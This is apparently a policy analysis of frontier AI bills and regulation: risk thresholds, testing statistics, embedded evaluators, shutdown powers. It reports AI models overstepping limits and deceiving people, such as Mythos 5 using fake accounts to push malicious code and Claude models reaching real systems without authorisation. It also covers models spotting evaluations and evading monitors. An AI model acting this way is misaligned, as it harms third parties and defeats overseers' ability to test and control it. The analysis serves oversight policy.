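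*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal science, defence, intelligence and health agencies set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and attach required safeguards to each level. It bases this system on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and on biosafety levels. Companies use the same structure, but here the government would decide both the capabilities that define each level and the safeguards required. It could include a level that no existing model has reached.

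The proposal allows six months for the work, which is probably too little. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) says that the most important requirements in OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* rely on methods that do not exist, although the blueprint argues that many building blocks of a federal system already do. Audits and comparable reports need agreed ways of evaluating severe risks, so requiring them all by law doesn't make them possible immediately. Biologists had decades of laboratory accidents to learn from before they settled on biosafety levels.

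Officials could begin with broad principles and add specific rules later. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches. A principle might say that frontier systems should be safe and secure, while a rule might require a developer to test for dangerous abilities by a particular protocol. Rules give companies more certainty and are easier and less costly to enforce, but they go out of date and can encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and are useful when the regulator doesn't know which conduct would be safest.

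"From Principles to Rules" recommends starting mainly with principles, with close oversight by regulators and third parties, while governments urgently build up expertise. The requirements should probably become more specific over time. Some can be specific from the start. A deadline for reporting incidents, such as 24 or 72 hours, is an obvious candidate because lawmakers can set one without understanding superintelligence.

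The recommendation depends on seven assumptions:

- Risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
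- Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

Most of these assumptions still seem right for B's developer two years later. The one about coping with uncertainty is wrong for C's developer, a start-up that would need to pay lawyers to find out what "appropriate" means. If the law ever applies to small companies, it should probably give them a short list of specific tasks.

The assumption about incentives has become stronger, which is a reason not to let companies apply a principle without close oversight. SB 53 includes the principle but not the close oversight. The recommendation works only if someone has the power to tell a company that its interpretation of the principle is inadequate.

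The Foundation for American Innovation praises the FRONTIER Act for leaving today's technical standards out of the statute, because they would soon be wrong or stop applying. That is a sound reason to keep them out of a statute, but it leaves open whether a regulator should issue them.

Lawmakers can also use a broader principle, such as a duty of care. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were considering one for AI companies in September. A duty of care generally requires the precautions that a reasonable company would take, so it tightens as better precautions become available, but a court usually decides what was reasonable after somebody has been hurt. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it, applied before release and required companies to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks,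 according to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). Amendments agreed with the governor later dropped that requirement and brought the law closer to SB 53.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The FRONTIER Act gives verifiers a more definite principle. They must judge whether a company has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier has to consider the probability and size of both. In the simplest reading, a model passes if

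B > p × H

where B is the expected benefit, H is the harm a catastrophe would do, and p is the chance that the model contributes to one.

Suppose a model is expected to bring $40 billion of benefit over the coming year and could contribute to a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. At a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, the expected harm is $10 billion and the model passes. At 1 percent, the expected harm is $100 billion and it fails. The result changes at 0.4 percent. Probably no one can measure such a chance that accurately, and a company that wants to release its model will prefer the lower estimate.

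The test has other weaknesses that better measurement would not fix. A model could pass even if it were certain to cause a catastrophe. If a model were sure to cause one incident that killed 60 people, and the verifier used the US Transportation Department's value of about $13 million for each life saved, the harm would be about $780 million. The model would pass against $40 billion of benefit, although such an incident counts as catastrophic under the bill.

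At the other extreme, the answer depends on how the verifier values lives. If the verifier prices eight billion deaths at $13 million each, the harm is about $100 quadrillion. A $40 billion benefit would then justify at most a 1 in 2.6 million chance of human extinction, which is far stricter than the 0.4 percent above. The bill doesn't say whether to put a price on lives, so a verifier could choose the method that suited its client.

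The test also gives a company no reason to make a passing model safer. At a 0.1 percent chance of harm, a $100 million safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, so it would be well worth buying. But the model already passes without it, and the verifier is told to recommend only the actions necessary to reach the acceptable level.

An absolute limit would forbid any risk above a fixed probability, whatever the benefits. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed one for major industrial sites. It would treat the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 a year, or 0.02 percent. That death threshold happens to be close to the one in the American bills.

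| Chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe in a year | Expected harm | Benefits of $40 billion outweigh it? | Within a 0.02 percent limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percent | $1 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 0.1 percent | $10 billion | Yes | No |
| 1 percent | $100 billion | No | No |

A limit prevents a company from justifying a larger risk with a more optimistic sales forecast, and it protects people who would share the danger but not the profits. It still requires an estimate of the risk. It could keep a very useful model off the market because of a 0.03 percent chance of catastrophe. A limit suited to a disaster that kills 50 people would also be much too high for one that causes $10 trillion in damage. The legislature would also have to decide whether to apply the limit to each model or to the whole industry. If the eighteen or so models above 10²⁵ FLOP were each at the limit, the chance of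 a catastrophe somewhere would be about 0.36 percent a year.

British practice combines a limit on risk with a duty to keep reducing risk below that limit until further precautions would cost grossly more than they were worth. Under this duty, the company would have to buy the $100 million safeguard. The verifier's job would also be easier, because two experts who disagree tenfold about the total risk may still agree that a particular safeguard would halve it. For frontier AI, a drafter could set strict limits for the worst outcomes and apply the duty to reduce risk to everything below them. The FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits and risks would then be one consideration instead of the whole test.

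### What B, C and D would owe

| Law or bill | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties under Articles 53 and 55 | Article 53, with fewer duties if it is free and open; Article 55 if the Commission designates it | The same as B, if the Act covers it |
| SB 53 | Framework, transparency report, incident and internal-use reports | None | The same as B, without a transparency report |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The duties of all three tiers | None | The same as B, without a transparency report |
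| AB 1 | Risk assessment before internal use and release; faster incident reports; state-assigned evaluators | None | Risk assessment before internal use, including recursive self-improvement; faster incident reports; state-assigned evaluators |

D is the strongest system, yet under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act its developer would have slightly fewer duties for it than for B, because both require a transparency report only on release. AB 1 comes closest to treating D differently because of its capabilities. SAFE's standards might also do so, but officials have not written them.

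A clause modelled on OpenAI's Critical level would fill the gap. It could bar a developer from running a model that can carry out AI research without human direction until the regulator has set a safety standard for such models and the developer has shown that its model meets it. The regulator would have a reason to write the standard early, since companies would be pressing for it, and the developer would have a reason to help write it. If the clause covered every developer, whatever its size or computing budget, it would apply to C's successor too.

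## Judging the safety of systems that outperform their human overseers

A clause that lets a company run System D only after showing that the system meets a safety standard needs somebody who can judge the evidence. That person would face three obstacles. D's agents would produce more text and code than people can read. D would solve research problems that its overseers can't, so they might miss a subtly bad answer. And D might recognise a test and behave better than usual during it.

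Existing models already produce more material than people can review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 481 million transcripts, which are records of what a model read, wrote and did. A person who spent five minutes on each would need about 20,000 working years. More reviewers or better software can help with volume, but they help much less when none of the reviewers can solve the problem, or when a model behaves well because it expects to be reviewed.

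### Answers that are easier to check than to find

People can often check a solution they could never have found. In July 2026, mathematicians learned that the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem dating from 1939, is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns polynomial formulas that turn one list of numbers into another. Under the conjecture, other polynomial formulas can always reverse the process if a certain quantity calculated from the original formulas' derivatives is the same nonzero number everywhere. Two different lists would then never give the same result.

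The AI model Fable helped find formulas that break this rule. A mathematician can check them by calculating the quantity, confirming that it never changes, and putting in two different lists that give the same result. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would be unlikely to find it.

People can also check a very long proof if its author writes it in a formal language such as Lean. A fairly small program then tests every step against the rules of logic, whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof. Somebody still has to read the statement being proved, because a flawless proof of the wrong statement is useless. But that is much less work than following thousands of steps.

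A drafter can use this by requiring D to deliver some of its work in a form that people can check. For example, if D rewrites the software that controls its own network access, the law could require the developer to obtain a machine-checked proof that the new version meets a specification written by human engineers.

Nobody can check the claim "D will not cause a catastrophe" in this way. A formal proof needs an exact statement, and nobody knows how to define a catastrophe in terms of a model's weights and outputs. Whether an output does harm depends on the people and machines that receive it. The claim also covers every situation D will meet, including ones nobody has imagined, and the first counterexample would be a catastrophe that had already happened.

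### How many clean tests a limit requires

Without a proof, a regulator can run many tests and estimate how often the system fails. Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of cases and the tests are independent, so that one result doesn't affect another. The chance of seeing no failures in n tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system's failure rate is 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is about 5 percent. A tester who sees none can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

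| Tests with no failures | Failure rate is probably below | Time for people to review the tests, at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 percent | 17 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 500 hours |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 25 working years |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 250 working years |

A single failure raises the number of tests needed for the one-in-a-million limit to about 4.7 million. If the developer then retrains the model to fix the fault, the result is a different model, so strictly speaking the test count should start again.

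A limit of one in a million may also be too lenient. If D's agents carried out 10,000 tasks a day, that limit would allow about one failure every 100 days. A yearly limit on catastrophe, such as the 0.02 percent limit from British industrial safety, is far harder to test. If B had a billion conversations a year, each could have at most a 2 in 10 trillion chance of causing a catastrophe, and showing this by testing alone would take about 15 trillion conversations without one.

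Aircraft engineers have a similar problem. Regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and nobody can run the billions of hours of testing needed to confirm this. Engineers instead estimate the failure rate from tests of individual parts and knowledge of how those parts fail, and they add independent backups. Nobody understands a large model's weights well enough to make the same kind of estimate.

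Actual tests of frontier models are often much smaller. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise 43 times. In nine of those runs (21 percent), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Schwab and colleagues' count of ten runs may include another model. With only 43 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 percent. If it was 20 percent, a tester who stopped after ten runs would have had about a one in nine chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions.

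The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to models for general release. The 21 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a customer's copy would misbehave.

### When the model suspects a test

The 3/n rule assumes that a system behaves in use as it does in tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a recent model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

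A model can suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently. But suppose a model suspects 90 percent of its tests, behaves perfectly whenever it does, and suspects nothing in ordinary use. Out of three million clean tests, only 300,000 would then be evidence of its ordinary behaviour. They would support an upper limit of one in 100,000 on its failure rate, instead of one in a million. If the model recognised every test, even a billion clean results would not show how it behaves in ordinary use.

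Safety test results are already hard to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason was improved training or awareness of the evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A regulator who saw only the better scores could not tell which explanation was right.

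Believing a situation is a test might also make a model behave worse. Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. A model that believed it was in a simulation might have treated a real company's computers as part of the exercise.

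Testers can make their tests more realistic, but a more capable model will probably be better at spotting how they differ from real use. Records of the model's ordinary work are often better evidence, because they show the behaviour the regulator wants to know about. But somebody has to run the model before those records exist.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is one of the most detailed attempts to argue that existing models are safe enough. One part concerns misalignment, meaning that a model's aims or behaviour differ from what its developer intended. Two of the argument's eight main claims are that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that severe, undetected misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Anthropic is less confident about what would happen if the second claim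 were wrong, and says only that catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

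The review, which METR describes as relatively lightweight, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions.

A developer can argue that a model couldn't cause a catastrophe, that it wouldn't try, or that somebody would stop it. METR's agreement depended mostly on the first argument, which gets weaker as models improve and is also getting harder to test. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That judgement drew partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

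METR (2026) gave a similar but uncertain opinion of Mythos 5.2, based on what it knew on 23 September. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

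D can do AI research without people, so METR's main reason for agreeing would not apply to it. D's developer would have to rely on alignment and safeguards, the weaker parts of Anthropic's argument. D might still be safe, but a regulator using present methods could not be very confident that it was.

A statute could therefore require a developer to state which of these arguments its approval depends on. An approval based on limited capability would lapse when tests could no longer show that limit. Otherwise, a company might keep relying on a conclusion about Mythos 5 after building something like D.

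### Putting the burden of proof on the developer

When the evidence about an AI system's safety is inconclusive, whether the company can run it depends on who has the burden of proof. The company can run the system if the regulator has to prove that it is dangerous, but has to wait if the company itself must prove that it is safe enough.

The U.S. Senate bill S.2938 puts little burden on the developer. The company has to take part in the testing programme before release, but its model doesn't have to pass. Even if the programme's officials sent B's developer an alarming report, the company could still lawfully release B.

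*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as an attempt to gather better evidence for later laws. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies can check the companies' claims. That seems reasonable while the state is learning about existing models. For a model like D, it would leave the most important decision with the company until the government's checks were good enough to show when the company was wrong.

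It makes sense to place the burden of proof on the developer, which holds most of the evidence and can produce more. The developer would usually submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. But a law that demands proof nobody can supply is in effect a ban. If a model may recognise tests, for example, three million clean tests would not prove that it meets a one-in-a-million limit. A legislature that wants to allow D under some conditions has to set a standard that a developer could meet, perhaps for a narrow use with strict limits on what D can reach. Because the FRONTIER Act compares benefits and risks, it would also need a rule about who must provide evidence for the estimated chance of a catastrophe.

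Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, makes a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. A company may report good results on alignment tests when training has simply taught the model to do well on them. Cotra wants evaluators to start by producing more evidence and publishing as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can form their own view.

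There is good reason to be wary of a law that merely requires an auditor to approve a safety case. A statute could also require the developer to state what result would disprove each of its claims. For example, "the model is unlikely to have strong hidden abilities" could become "an outside team with the model's weights and one month for retraining will not raise its score on this test by more than ten points", which an outside team could then check. The precise version covers much less than the original claim. A developer might also choose an easy test, so the regulator would need the power to choose a different one.

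### Evaluators inside the company

California's AB 1 would place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers, and the draft SAFE AI Act would do the same with government evaluators. Mowshowitz sums up AB 1 largely as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and real enforcement. Maloy says in a statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs that SAFE would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), lists embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation and says that his company already works with some.

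An evaluator inside D's company could examine D's ordinary work, where D would have less reason to suspect a test. The evaluator could also read training records, ask engineers about a strange result, and compare D's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary work. An outside tester who has only the finished model can do little of this.

Experience with voluntary arrangements suggests what the law should guarantee. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access to information about how much AI was speeding up its research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a legitimate reason,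 particularly if the public wants AI development to slow down, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. Gyges points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, that METR has only about 35 employees, and that it accepts free use of AI companies' models for its research, though it refuses cash. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also rejects the comparison with bank examiners, because examiners work for the government and banks can't opt out of them.

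The concern about withdrawing access is strong, and a statute could address it. The argument that METR can't be critical is weaker, since its October review was quite harsh and Anthropic let it through with only minor edits. Under AB 1, the state would assign the evaluators, so a company could not choose friendly ones. But California would probably have to recruit from the same small group of specialists, many of whom have friends at the companies or could earn far more there. The law would need to fund good salaries and set rules on conflicts of interest, including a waiting period before evaluators could join a company they had evaluated.

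A statute should also separate what the regulator sees from what the public sees. Evaluators could send the regulator a complete report that the company couldn't edit, while the company could request redactions in the public version. METR's assessment includes a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The statute could require a similar table, so that readers would at least know what kind of evidence was missing.

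### Human approval and AI-assisted review

Many drafters require a human to oversee the system. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires this for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The article doesn't apply to general-purpose models as such, and it would be difficult to apply to D's research. If D's agents took 50,000 actions a day and a person spent one minute approving each, the company would need more than 100 full-time reviewers, who would probably end up approving almost everything.

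A shorter list of actions would give reviewers time to think. The law could require human approval before D:

- started a training run above a stated size
- gained access to a new network or account
- changed any software that monitors it
- moved or copied model weights

This would give reviewers less to review, but it would not make the material easier to understand. A reviewer might spend an hour studying D's plan for training a successor and still not understand why it should work. The reviewer should be free to refuse approval for that reason alone, and to ask for a simpler plan or smaller experiments first, so that a signature is evidence that the reviewer understood the plan.

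AI systems can help people review transcripts. In its first search for cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The AI agent it used to find relevant transcripts had missed a set with internet access. The company discovered this set in August while preparing transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident in it, from January. It then searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2 percent) that this search flagged. The two-stage search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

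The search covered more material than any human team could have, but it depended on signs that somebody had thought to look for. If D put a small error into many safety experiments, the transcripts might contain nothing as obvious as an IP address, and each error might look like an honest mistake. An AI reviewer could also share the blind spots of the model it was reviewing, especially if the same company had trained both.

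*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. AI reviewers often rely on the reasoning an agent writes while planning, as well as on its actions. AISI's tests of new models suggest that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than it had expected. A law that required a company to monitor written reasoning might lose much of its value if models stopped revealing their plans there.

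A better rule would require the company to show how well its reviewer worked. Evaluators could plant transcripts of known misbehaviour among the real ones and count how many the reviewer caught. By the 3/n rule, a reviewer that caught all 300 planted cases would probably miss fewer than 1 percent of similar ones. That estimate wouldn't cover a new form of sabotage that D might invent and the evaluators hadn't planted. The law could reduce this risk by requiring a second reviewer from a different developer and human checks on a random sample.

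### Defining loss of control and scheming

A legislature can also require a company to report specified behaviour, whether or not anyone has judged the model safe. Such a rule depends on good definitions. S.2938 defines a "loss-of-control scenario" by listing seven alternatives, any one of which is enough to meet the definition.

| What the system does | An ordinary event that could qualify |
|---|---|
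| Behaves contrary to its instructions or programming | B writes 120 words for a user who asked for 100 |
| Deviates from its designers' or operators' rules | B gives away the end of a film despite a rule against spoilers |
| Alters operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation | Few; this is close to the usual meaning |
| Operates beyond the intended scope | A pupil uses a tutoring app to plan a holiday |
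| Pursues goals that differ from the intended ones | A racing program circles to collect points instead of finishing |
| Subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms | Few; this is also close to the usual meaning |
| "Otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity" | None, though the harm may be hard to prove |

Only the last alternative mentions harm. The definition also applies to any AI system, so A could meet it by writing "fifteen" when the speaker said "fifty". A court might read the earlier alternatives more narrowly because of their title, but a drafter shouldn't depend on that.

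The breadth of the definition in S.2938 does limited damage, because the definition mainly determines what the testing programme measures. Officials would collect data on the likelihood of incidents, and almost any model would be close to 100 percent likely to break at least one instruction. The breadth would do much more damage if a legislature copied the definition into a reporting law. If B handled 100 million requests a day and broke an instruction in one percent of them, its developer would have to file a million reports a day, and officials would be unlikely to notice the important one.

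The U.S. Senate bill defines "scheming behavior" as behavior "to deceive human designers or operators", including by hiding true capabilities and objectives or trying to subvert oversight or shutdown. The definition could cover a model that bluffs when playing poker against its tester. It might also cover a model that follows its developer's instruction to keep some of its abilities secret from a business customer, if the customer counts as an operator.

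The definition is too narrow in another way. According to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 used fake accounts during AISI's test to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. That developer neither designed nor operated the model, so the deception might not count as scheming under S.2938. It would clearly count as loss of control, because it went beyond the intended scope. The word "to" also suggests that deception must be the purpose of the behaviour, so a company could say its model made a mistake.

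A reporting duty would work better if it listed events that an investigator could confirm from records. A developer could have to report when its system, without authorisation:

- enters an account, computer or network
- disables, changes or avoids monitoring or a shutdown mechanism
- copies model weights outside approved storage
- tells someone responsible for overseeing it something about its actions that its own logs contradict

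The last item would still cover some honest errors, so the law could allow a monthly summary of errors that had no further effect and require a report within hours of any event that reached outside the company. S.2938 counts an attempt as an incident. That rule is worth keeping because an attack that fails today may succeed with the next model. The Hugging Face attack would be reportable under this list even though nobody was injured.

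### Applying the responses to System D

D's developer could start with claims about the restraints on D, which are easier to check than claims about its intentions. Suppose D has a trillion weights of two bytes each, so a complete copy is two terabytes. If the company's hardware limited outgoing data to one megabyte a second, sending a copy would take about 23 days, giving monitors time to notice. Engineers could confirm that limit without understanding D. The limit wouldn't stop D from sending a short piece of malicious code or persuading an employee to carry out a disk.

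The regulator could first approve D for a narrow use, such as research on small models with no internet access and with human approval for the actions listed earlier. State-assigned evaluators would choose random samples of D's work and plant known sabotage to measure how often the AI reviewers catch it. The company would report any attempt by D to get around the restrictions. If D completed 10,000 tasks a day for 300 days without a serious failure, those three million results would support the claim that its serious failure rate is below one in a million.

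Those results would apply only to that version of D, doing that kind of work, and only if the reviewers had caught the failures. A regulator couldn't safely extend them to a version with internet access or to a successor that D had designed. Also, if the company replaced D with a stronger model every three months, no version would run for the full 300 days.

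## Writing powers to stop, slow or prohibit a system

If an evaluator finds that System D is sabotaging its own research, the finding helps only if somebody has the legal power to stop D. American bills contain four main kinds of power, from narrowest to broadest: emergency orders against a particular model, approval before release, limits on the pace of AI development, and an outright ban.

When a model's risks are uncertain, an emergency power lets it keep running until an official can justify stopping it, while an approval rule keeps it off the market until its developer can justify releasing it.

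### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could apply to the whole model or only to certain uses or customers. It could also let work continue if the developer adds a safeguard. For example, the Secretary could allow a model to run experiments but cut off its internet access.

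The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip that step if the risk was too urgent. A final order requires a written finding that sets out the facts. This is the longest the process could take if the developer asked for a hearing on the last possible day:

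| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order, which binds it immediately |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide the case after the hearing |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has issued a final one |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

The Secretary could renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts. Keeping D switched off permanently would therefore take about four findings a year. If the Secretary missed the day-45 deadline, the provisional order would lapse, and a new one would need materially different facts. A slow department could lose control of a dangerous model this way, so the bill should let a court extend the deadline.

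At the hearing, the Secretary has to support the order with "adequate evidence", a phrase the bill doesn't define. The Secretary can choose the hearing officer. No court can examine the evidence until there is a final order. The federal district court in Washington can then overturn the order if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, and either side can appeal. A Secretary who wanted to hurt a company could therefore delay its model for 45 days and let the order lapse without a judge examining the evidence.

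The trigger is an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a "present or impending" one, so a court might accept an order when the risk exists now but the harm could be years away. That would help with D, whose successors may be more dangerous than D.

An order would also cover modified versions of the model, and any model later trained in substantial part on its outputs, weights or internal representations. The company therefore could not escape the order by retraining D. But D might contribute the design and code of a successor trained on ordinary data, and the clause might not cover that successor. The clause should also cover models that the restricted model helped to design.

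Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day for each violation, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. Rep. Trahan's office says in its summary that these orders would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That rule would discourage improvised measures like June's export-control directive, although officials could still restrict a model by citing a different reason, such as espionage.

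Other members of Congress have proposed similar powers. A July bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The draft SAFE AI Act includes emergency authority to respond to a "serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress under which a judge would decide whether to stop a model. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of casualties or damage above the FRONTIER Act's thresholds. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.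 This list is shorter than the FRONTIER Act's and omits chemical and nuclear weapons.

Under the draft bill described in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from any independent evaluator's report. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't also tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. A judge would probably consider that harm anyway, since the department's whole case would be about it, but lawyers could more easily argue that it counts for less if the statute lists only the harms of an order.

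Congress has used both designs for dangerous workplaces. Under the Mine Act of 1977, a federal inspector who finds an imminent danger can order miners out immediately, and the mine's operator can contest the order later. Under a 1970 law covering most other workplaces, the Labor Secretary has to ask a federal court to stop the danger. D seems closer to the mine, because if its agents complete 10,000 tasks a day, they would finish another 140,000 while a court took two weeks to decide.

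Anthropic has some reason to prefer a judge. June's directive forced it to withdraw Fable 5, and it was also fighting the Pentagon in court over its blacklisting as a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. But Anthropic's own policy framework asked for governments to have that blocking power, and the October draft would make it difficult to use.

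The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim concludes that the draft might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today, but he credits it with good rules on company security and ways of handling containment failures and automated AI research. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the bill after the criticism. The company's head of federal affairs called the wording on state law "not precise enough".

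A compromise would let the Secretary stop a model immediately for up to 14 days and require a judge's approval for anything longer. The judge would decide without deferring to the Secretary and would have to weigh the harm on both sides. This would protect companies from a long, politically motivated shutdown while letting the government act within hours.

### Approval before release

A 2023 licensing proposal from the Office of Sen. Blumenthal would have required developers of sophisticated general-purpose AI models, such as GPT-4, to register with an independent oversight body. To keep a licence, a developer would have had to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting.

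According to Hashim and colleagues, Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December 2026, goes further by requiring approval for each advanced model before release. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) argues that Congress let social-media companies regulate themselves and shouldn't repeat the mistake.

Under such a law, a planned release is enough to trigger the regulator's power, so officials can keep a model off the market without evidence of danger. A regulator in the Commerce Department makes the decision. In practice, the burden falls on the developer, which can't release its model until it gets a favourable decision. Unless a statute provides otherwise, a company can ask a federal court to review a refusal or to order an agency to end an unreasonable delay, but judges usually give agencies considerable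 deference on technical questions.

The law also has to settle what happens if the regulator runs out of time. A new medicine stays off the American market until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, however late the agency is. By contrast, companies planning a large merger can usually complete it after a waiting period unless the government acts. OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules resembles merger review. It would require a CAISI evaluation before a model's release, but CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the strength of such a requirement is limited by CAISI's capacity to keep up.

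That capacity could become expensive. If 30 models a year needed approval and each review occupied ten specialists for two months, the agency would need 50 specialists for reviews alone. If it had too few, a medicine-style rule would hold back safe models, while a merger-style rule would let untested ones through. For the most capable models, delaying a safe one seems much easier to correct than releasing an untested one.

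A requirement for approval before release would not cover D, because its developer will never release it. The SAFE AI Act addresses this by having government evaluators test models before internal use as well. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, even if those models had passed the tests.

### Rules that slow AI research

Pacing rules limit how fast companies can improve AI, without requiring anyone to show that a particular model is dangerous. California's SB 27 contains two such rules, which Lifland and colleagues analyse. One caps the share of computing power that a very large developer may use for frontier AI research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The other makes the developer wait before using a new model to automate that research. During the wait, the developer could still train the model further,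 evaluate it, sell it, or use it for safety and security work. The bill leaves the size of the cap and the length of the wait blank.

Suppose the company behind B and D has 100,000 chips like those in the earlier training example. It could train D in about 145 days using all of them, or in 482 days under a 30 percent cap. If the company doubled its number of chips, the capped run would take 241 days, because the cap limits the share of computing power and not the amount. The cap would therefore slow a company much less if the company could keep buying chips.

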